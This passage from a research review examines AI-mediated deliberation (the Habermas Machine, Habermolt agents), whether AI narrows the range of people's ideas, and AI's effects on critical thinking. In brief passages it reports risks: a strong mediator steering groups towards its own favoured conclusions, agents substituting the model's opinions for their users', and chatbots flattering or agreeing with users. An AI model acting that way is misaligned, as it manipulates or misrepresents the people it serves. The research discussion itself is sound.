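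Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents discuss an issue and make recommendations, have the same limit. They typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*.

Consulting many people seriously is possible but slow. In the early 2000s, Americans raised concerns that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for instance to the elderly. Rounds of public consultation led to a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the formula, but the process took 20 years. A language model can take in a thousand written opinions at once, so it might make such consultations much faster.

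### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

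Participants work in groups of about five but never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to draft many candidate statements for the group. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes and shows the group the highest-ranked statements.

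The members then rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private. The drafting model uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group votes on these too. Finally, each member chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The system can combine rankings by the Schulze method, which picks any statement that beats every other one head to head. Suppose five residents rank three statements about the high street: close it to cars, keep it open, or close it at weekends as a trial. Two residents rank closure first, two rank keeping it open first, and all four rank the trial second. The fifth ranks the trial first. The trial beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one resident ranked it first.

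But if three residents had put closure first, closure would have won whatever the other two thought. The voting rule favours a compromise only when no statement is the first choice of a majority. Any further protection for a minority depends on what the model drafts and how it responds to criticism.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were trained and received a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced mediator. The machine was also faster, taking seconds where people took several minutes.

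Participants chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have favoured it just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine wrote some of the later statements without access to the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements written with the criticisms above those written without them, which is good evidence that criticism improved the text, at least in the participants' judgement.

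Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group split three to two, one person joining the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is about the same as one person doing so in every five such groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

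People in 75 other groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. They couldn't reply to one another, though, so the experiment shows that mediation reduced division more than silent reading did, but not that it works better than conversation. Tessler and colleagues found a similar movement towards agreement when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure, rather than the AI, was responsible.

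The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, apparently because the minority had criticised the first version. But participants still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

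In April and May 2023, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions of an hour each. On five of the nine, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across the groups:

| Position | Support before (%) | Support after (%) |
|---|---|---|
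| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the others. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that the machine's statements had leaned towards the positions that gained support. But every group used the machine, so some of the change may have come from spending time on the question. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real assemblies include, and no decision depended on the result.

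### Whether people can agree without sharing reasons

A mediator might offer the residents this statement: "We want a high street that is safe and welcoming for everyone." All of them could endorse it, but it would leave out the pharmacist's point that her deliveries have to come by van. The Habermas Machine chooses statements by predicting how highly people will rank them. If people like vague statements, nothing else in the selection process favors keeping the arguments in.

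*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus.

Tessler and colleagues themselves asked in their 2024 paper whether agreement is a desirable aim. They answered that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it because it sets out their disagreement fairly. Their 2026 assessment gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote. For the high street, such a statement might record that most residents want closure, that the pharmacist doesn't, and that the dispute is about deliveries before nine in the morning.

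This shows that a mediator can preserve reasons, but not that a mediator trained to win endorsement usually will. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', which is evidence against the charge that its statements are vague, at least in small groups. The raters saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The designers warn that in much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements".

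There is some evidence of such a trade-off. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning the opinions in a deliberation into one statement. No method did best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something to act on. The test covered only ten deliberations, and language models scored the results.

A better test would look at reasons directly. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, let *c* be the correlation between their ratings and *p* the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is then

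*DRI* = 1 − 2 × (average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs).

For example, two residents might both want to close the high street, and their policy rankings might have a correlation of 0.9. But one wants cleaner air and the other hopes to raise the value of his flat, so their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of only 0.1. The difference is 0.8, so their index is 1 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.6. Two other residents might have a correlation of −0.5 on both measures. They score a perfect 1 because they disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about the considerations.

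Unlike a count of endorsements, the index can therefore detect agreement that doesn't rest on shared reasons. But people who share the same false beliefs and draw the same conclusion from them also score 1. The index would give a much better idea of whether a mediator had improved a group's thinking if it were used alongside a test of factual knowledge.

### Larger groups and stronger models

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if a group holds mistaken beliefs, it may produce a well-written statement that repeats them. Its designers suggest adding an AI that answers participants' questions from balanced sources, or one that helps people put their views into words before the group deliberation begins. They accept that one-to-one coaching would also create opportunities for manipulation.

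Fairness is also a concern. The second model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would in effect miscount their votes. Participants could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement their way. They had little reason to do this in the experiments, but they would if a council were going to act on the result.

The experiments tested groups of no more than five. If a model summarised a thousand opinions, nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of them. Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages, starting with a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table would agree on a statement. The model would then mediate between the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally between the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

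This makes the process easier to check, but the seating could affect which views reach the final stage. Suppose 100 of the residents need to park near the shops because they can't walk far. If one of them sits at each table, and each table's statement leaves out any point that only one member raised, their objection disappears in the first stage. If all 100 sit together at ten tables in the same cluster, their objection reaches the final stage as the unanimous view of one of the ten clusters.

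More capable models would help with some of this. The machine used versions of Chinchilla, a language model that was already old in 2024, and newer models probably write clearer drafts and keep track of more opinions. But the machine's success came more from training on people's rankings than from capability. This training is why the small Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that had instructions but no special training.

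A stronger mediator would also predict more accurately what people will endorse, which would make it better at finding bland statements as well as good ones. It might also be able to steer a group towards a conclusion the mediator favours. An analysis found no such influence in the citizens' assembly, but the model used there was weak by today's standards. Since then, AI advocates have been more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations, and a mediator has the advantage that people don't expect it to take sides.

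### Keeping people in conversation with each other

The Habermas Machine's procedure never requires participants to answer each other. If a pharmacist writes to the machine that closing her street would block her deliveries, the machine rewrites the group's statement, and a neighbour who wants the closure never has to tell her how she will get them. The gains from group reasoning that Mercier and Sperber describe came from people attacking and defending each other's arguments, so a mediator that keeps people apart may lose those gains.

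The designers acknowledge part of this drawback, saying that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, which may make an agreement harder to carry out. But people may be more honest when nobody can judge them for their views. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* responds that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

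An AI mediator can improve deliberation by helping people talk directly to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested changes to their messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and advocate their views.

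Neither person's policy positions changed. That is reassuring to those who fear that AI will manipulate people, but Popper thought a discussion succeeded when it changed the participants' minds to some extent. A more polite conversation preserves the chance that people will learn something, but doesn't ensure it.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to support human discussion and leave the judgements to people. They argue that AI should preserve people's freedom to choose, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and add to active citizenship instead of replacing it. On Pol.is, one of the platforms they discuss, people vote on short statements by other participants, and software groups the voters by opinion and shows where the groups agree. The platform has no reply button, which stops people from trading insults but also from answering objections.

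They favour AI that finds agreement among positions people have written over AI that generates a consensus text. The Habermas Machine does the latter, although its users criticise and vote on everything it writes. The distinction is also less firm than it looks, because someone must still select or summarise when thousands of people contribute. Enríquez and colleagues cite research by Zhu and others in which language models' summaries under-represented minority views and depended on the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine may have avoided this because minorities could criticise the first draft, and any summariser could let people do the same.

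AI can also question people before they meet. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, a model asked people to explain their own arguments and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they thought more about other perspectives and not because their arguments improved. A council could use a tool like this before a public meeting without having the AI write any part of the outcome.

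### Public consultations so far

Governments have begun to use such tools. In 2025 the technology office of Washington, D.C. deployed Deliberation.io, a platform with AI features that communities can adapt and audit (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). In France, the Democratic Commons project brings together more than thirty researchers and Make.org, which runs civic platforms. The project has identified thirteen uses for AI in public life, from comparing candidates' programmes to helping citizens set an assembly's agenda.

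Reber (2025), who helps direct the project, describes it in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*. He says the potential of language models in citizen participation "remains largely unrealized". He thinks most platforms let people express themselves only briefly and with little interaction, so they amount to better surveys rather than deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues say the evidence shows that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in well-designed settings, but not that they already work reliably in practice.

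The kidney consultation set a higher standard because it changed a rule that affected patients. Tessler, Argyle, Anthis and their colleagues measured opinions, satisfaction and the quality of conversations, but did not follow a recommendation through to a government decision. If a council ignored its AI-mediated assembly, it would gain little from the members' approval of their statement.

### Agents that speak for citizens

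Even with a fast mediator, people need time to read and write, so some researchers want AI agents to deliberate on people's behalf. Low and colleagues run a public website, Habermolt, where agents already do this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins deliberations by itself, writes an opinion in the user's name, proposes group statements and ranks the other agents' proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them.

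By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. That is about 15 opinions per agent, far more than most people would write. Users need not know about most of the debates their agents join.

The agents' opinions resembled each other too closely. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes alone, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes on a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. This pattern suggests that the agents were partly giving the model's opinion instead of the user's, although only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views.

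Flechtner found the same problem in groups made up entirely of AI agents. He reviewed 1,980 runs in which five agents discussed one of twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were as respectful as people and gave reasons just as well, but they began with about a third of the diversity of human groups. Their scores on the Deliberative Reason Index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical rather than ethical questions. The agents' views spread further apart during deliberation, whereas people's views moved closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not make them behave like people. Flechtner, who used leading models of the time, concludes that language models can support human deliberation but shouldn't replace the participants.

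Anthis and colleagues also saw how readily agents agree. They ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted a policy on AI, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To produce real conflict, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

In 5,947 of these budget discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence. So did agents that spoke later, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 compared with four other companies' models. None of this meant that the people they represented had a better case. If citizens learned which instructions worked, everyone would have an incentive to send a long-winded and stubborn agent, and those who could afford the best model would also have an advantage.

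The researchers then asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting such a budget. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves alongside four AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent in their place, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. They judged the first two about equally fair. No other humans took part in the discussions, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with an ordinary meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

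Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one said it had been "steamrolled". People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves. That difference is small, but these people had just given an interview on the topic and knew that a discussion was taking place.

An agent that mostly gets a person's views right could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have no say. But it can report only its user's existing views, or its guess at them. If the pharmacist's agent accepts evening deliveries on her behalf, she may not find out why, and the other residents never hear from her that the pharmacy closes at five.

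## Whether AI narrows the range of ideas people hold

On the website Habermolt, AI agents representing different people often wrote very similar opinions. It would matter much more if the people who use AI came to think alike. Levy hopes that machines would value human critics because humans differ from machines, but people who had absorbed a model's assumptions would share its mistakes and be unable to correct them. Narrowing would also support fears of displacement, since a public that mostly repeats AI output has stopped making and testing its own ideas.

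Researchers have measured similarity among AI models' outputs, among the texts people write, and among people's beliefs, and writers often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Suppose a thousand residents ask chatbots about a plan to build houses on a flood plain, the chatbots all give the same three objections, and the residents repeat those objections in letters to the council. Some residents may have made up their minds before they asked for help with the letter, and others may not believe what they signed, so the similar letters don't show that AI has brought their views of the plan closer together.

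The range of ideas people hold can narrow because debate has worked, as when people stop believing that the Earth is flat. The usual measures of similarity would show the same narrowing if a good idea disappeared because nobody heard it.

### What models write

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

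When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the largest group of answers compared time to a river.

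Jiang and colleagues don't know why this happens, but another of their findings suggests a possible cause. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared these ratings with the scores of reward models, which developers use to grade answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less closely when people thought several answers were about equally good. A reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher could train a language model to stop giving the other.

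Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 looks high only when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone. Even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity is 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so the models' answers do converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers implied.

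Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river, as did 80.5 per cent of those from 15 newer models. This difference doesn't show that newer models are more varied, because the wording of the request differed slightly and the models came from different companies. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

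Neither team compared the models' answers with people's. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of poets might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Shared errors matter more for criticism than shared metaphors do. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that decision-makers who rely on the same model can make the same mistakes. When they do, a second opinion from someone who uses that model is much less useful than it seems.

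### What people write with a model's help

The best recent experiment on writing separates having an idea from expressing it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some wrote without AI, some received metaphors and explanations from a model, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the model only to help explain it. The researchers then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic. Higher scores mean less variety:

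| Writers | No AI | AI suggested the metaphor | AI helped only with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied them. When people supplied the metaphor and AI helped with the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied, but the explanations became more similar in style. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers, which fits the view that people with different backgrounds contribute different ideas. With AI suggestions, the difference between the two groups was too small to detect.

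Independent evaluators gave higher ratings to writers who had received ideas from AI, so each writer had a reason to accept the suggestions, even though the group ended up with a narrower set of metaphors. A writer who refused them would do little to preserve the group's variety and might lose readers to those who accepted.

Dong and Yakura also tested whether machines could replace the variety that people provide, which Levy conceded they might. They gave three models personas based on the real participants' age, education, first language and other details. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one where AI had supplied the ideas. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the variety of people writing without AI. Turning up a setting that makes output more random increased variety up to a point, after which one older model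 became more varied only by writing nonsense, with about one word in seven not in the dictionary.

This supports Levy, but it is a preprint about metaphors, and stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.6. An experiment by Padmakumar and He is closer to public debate. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports their finding that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when written with a model. The same paper describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which AI made the style more uniform but left the main content the same. People can still disagree when they write in a similar style.

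### What people believe

The evidence on beliefs is much thinner, and most of it doesn't show convergence. In the largest experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade.

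Opinions became more spread out after people talked to chatbots, whereas they should have converged if chatbots make people think alike. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 for proposals about American politics and by 0.10 for proposals about chatbots, though the difference from the travel group could have been chance (*p* = 0.07). When citizens had discussed the same proposals with each other in earlier deliberative polls, the spread fell by 0.13, but those citizens also had balanced briefings and could question experts.

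The six models nevertheless had very similar effects on people's average views. If everyone moves one point in the same direction, the spread of opinion stays the same, so a measure of diversity would not show the change. Such a shift could matter a great deal if the models were all wrong about the same thing.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found that talking to AI models also shifted people's values in a shared direction. Two hundred Americans wrote advice for people with real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who had talked to a model gave more priority to personal interests over social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The effect had almost disappeared by the next task, and the researchers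 detected no convergence in people's values or advice, though with only 200 people in four groups they could have missed a small convergence.

People move towards the positions an AI presents to them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the share of participants who agreed with the AI's position rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 on matters of opinion. If many users heard the same position, their views would therefore probably become more alike. But chatbots also adapt to their users. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared human and AI advice on how much to give to charity. The AI shifted towards the views of the people it advised, and its advice didn't change how much they gave. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would preserve the range of opinion but would also leave people's mistakes uncorrected.

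Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, tested what happens when people and models pass opinions to one another. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and rewrote it. The researchers coded statements as 1, 0 or −1 and measured their variance. The variance ended at 0.45 with only people, averaged 0.36 with only AI, and ended at 0.20 with equal numbers of both.

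The mixed group therefore converged most, and the statements against the claim disappeared. But Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed versions only once each, on one question, so the difference may be due to chance. They also asked participants to choose what the group would agree with, which encourages convergence and doesn't show what they believed.

None of these studies followed people who had used the same model every day for years. If AI narrows beliefs slowly, ten-minute conversations would not show it.

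### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop between people and AI models could slowly make a whole population confident in a false belief that would be very hard to correct. Models learn from what people write and prefer, people learn from models, and companies train the next models on what those people go on to write.

In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, the AI and each person take a new measurement, with random error. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own measurements with the people's latest estimates. The parameter *λ*₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and *λ*₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face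 value.

The loop makes everyone count the same evidence twice. Suppose Maria tells the AI her estimate. The AI includes it in its answer, and Maria takes the answer as independent support for what she thought already. She reports her increased confidence, which the AI treats as new evidence. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. The group locks in a false value if

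(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

In this model, the group eventually reaches the truth if the number of people, multiplied by their trust in the AI and by the AI's trust in them, is below 1. Old beliefs passed between the people and the AI then don't build up enough to outweigh new measurements. With 100 people and one AI, trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the product exactly at the threshold of 1. If trust rises to 0.2 in each direction, the product is 4, so old beliefs quadruple in weight each time they pass from the people to the AI and back, while the weight of people's own measurements grows only at a steady rate. The group soon becomes too confident for any new measurement to change its view.

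The result is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here means anything other than exactly right, and the theorem doesn't specify how large the error will be. In the model, people's errors are independent, so the errors in a large group's early estimates would mostly cancel out and the group might lock in a value very close to the truth. The danger is greater when people start with the same error, as when nearly everyone thought the sun went round the Earth. The loop could then stop later evidence from correcting them.

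People in the model also never talk to each other or notice the double counting. Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to pass. A poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. The researchers add that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data could counteract the loop.

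They then simulated the loop in words. They gave a hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, views taken from a Reddit debating forum and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the copies' opinions converged towards one end of the scale. The authority was another copy of the same model, so some of this may reflect that model's tendencies. In another simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral pulled groups away from extreme views. How a simulated AI affects opinion evidently depends on how its designers set it up.

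Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree, and focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

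Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new model version replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

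These data show what people typed, which may differ from what they believed. Someone who starts using a chatbot only for tax questions will mention fewer moral concepts without having lost any. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. A chatbot company could run a much better test by randomly giving some users a model that gives more varied answers and asking all of them about their beliefs a year later.

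### When the individual gains and the group loses

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) ask what happens to a culture when people copy whichever way of using AI gets the best results. They distinguish between using AI as a complement, where people take its suggestions but produce most of the work themselves, and using it as a substitute, where AI produces most of the work. They warn of "cultural collapse", in which reliance on AI reduces variety and innovation and slows cumulative culture.

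Their model extends one by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The shortfall in a typical attempt is *α*, and the spread of results is *β*. If *N* people copy someone, the best of them can expect to exceed that person's skill by

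*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*.

Progress therefore depends on rare successes, which become rarer when results are less spread out. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both *α* and *β*, and that substitution reduces both more than complementary use does. In one comparison, complementary use cuts the shortfall by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both. The table applies those cuts to a group of 1,000 people with invented starting values of 5 for *α* and 1 for *β*:

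| Everyone's use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Substitution gives the average person the best result in any one generation, but the group improves only about half as fast as it would without AI. If substitution cut the spread by 70 per cent instead of 50, the best learner would be less skilled than the person they copied, and the group's skill would decline. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulations, groups that adopted substitution led at first, but those that adopted complementary use overtook them after 18 generations.

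When anyone could copy anyone else's use of AI, substitution always won, because people copied whoever was doing well at the time. Competition between groups could reverse this. In a single run, the researchers divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, with 85 per cent of the contacts through which people copied each other's use of AI occurring within a group. Substitution then spread slowly between groups, so the group that used AI as a complement had time to outperform the others, which then copied it. In a larger set of runs with different settings, complementary use won only when more than 90 per cent of contacts were within groups.

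Zhong and colleagues conclude that societies should preserve boundaries between organisations and encourage different models. Preserving boundaries is in tension with open debate, in which outsiders can challenge a group's ideas. The two may be compatible if universities, newspapers and countries keep different rules for using AI but still read and criticise one another's work.

Zhong and colleagues assumed these effects on learning, so their model isn't evidence that AI has them. They acknowledge that Henrich's model has had little direct testing, and that AI might speed up learning enough to outweigh the loss of variety. They also assumed that AI never discovers anything, which is harder to accept now that AI systems produce new mathematics.

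Dong and Yakura's experiment supports the conflict between individual and group benefit, since AI's ideas raised writers' ratings but reduced the variety of what they wrote collectively. But it suggests that complementary use may be better defined by whether people do their own thinking than by how much of the text they write. Someone who asks a model for an idea and then writes every word herself counts as a complementary user, even though taking the idea from the model was the step that reduced variety.

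### Where AI adds ideas

AI has most clearly widened human practice in Go, where professionals who studied AlphaGo's moves went on to find new ones of their own. Zhong and colleagues expect AI to help most in fields with a defined goal, like Go. They see more long-term risk in open-ended fields such as the arts, where part of the work is finding new goals.

Political argument is mostly open-ended, but AI can still bring people ideas that are new to them. A voter in a town where everyone opposes a land tax may first hear the case for it from a chatbot. That case is new to her town even though it already existed elsewhere. If the chatbot gives every town the same case, each town's range of ideas grows, but the towns become more alike.

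More capable systems might find arguments that nobody has thought of, as AlphaGo found new moves in Go. Everyone who consulted these systems would get the same new arguments, so the stock of ideas could grow while people's views became more alike. That would be a good result overall if the arguments were sound and people could test them. Go players can test a new move in an afternoon, but a country may need decades to find out whether a new kind of pension works.

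Simple changes to a prompt can make today's models give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of rewording their request for a metaphor. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to reject whatever most models would say, cut the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, so some of the added variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas. Companies could build such instructions into their products so that users wouldn't have to add them.

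Changing when people consult a model may do more. Dong and Yakura cite two studies in which people kept more of their original ideas when they thought about the problem before using AI. In their own experiment, non-native speakers who used AI in their first language seemed to produce more varied metaphors, but they chose which language to use, and the evidence is weak. A chatbot could first ask users, in the language they think in, for their own view. Many would find this annoying when they only wanted an answer.

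## Whether people keep the habit of critical thinking

A chatbot that asks people for their own views before it answers helps only if they still form views and can defend them. Open critical debate needs people who can find faults in an argument and are willing to let others find faults in theirs. People who let AI read and reason for them could get out of practice at finding faults. Flattery from AI could also make them less willing to accept criticism, because someone whose chatbot always agrees with her may find real critics tiresome.

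A person can keep the skill of criticism but lose the willingness to have their own views criticized, or the reverse. A lawyer might still be able to find the flaws in her opponent's case but never doubt her own, while a student might welcome correction but be unable to tell good criticism from bad. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, people are poor critics of their own arguments and rely on listeners to object. This suggests that flattery is especially dangerous, because a flattering chatbot takes the listener's place without objecting.

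### Tests after the AI is gone

The best-known study of how AI affects thinking ability is also one of the weakest. In 2025 Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT and unaided groups swapped conditions. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

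Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 people. They found that *Your Brain on ChatGPT* gives opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They also argue that weaker brain connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who had no help, so outside help doesn't always create a cognitive debt. A simpler explanation for ChatGPT users' difficulty quoting their essays is that people remember less of a text they didn't write.

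Larger randomised trials provide better evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Some participants worked through a set of problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which had already been given the answers, while a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

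| Task | Solved, AI group and controls (%) | Skipped, AI group and controls (%) | Solved among those attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57 and 74 | 20 and 11 | 71 and 83 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71 and 77 | 10 and 7 | 79 and 83 |
| Reading comprehension | 76 and 89 | 8 and 1 | 83 and 90 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment the researchers screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment could have been due to chance.

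### Less effort or less skill

These results probably reflect lower effort and missed practice more than lost skill, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The last column of the table, which divides the share of problems solved by the share attempted, shows that giving up explains only part of the gap. But people may also have tried less hard at the problems they did attempt, since nobody earned more for a right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people find unaided work more burdensome after watching an AI finish in seconds.

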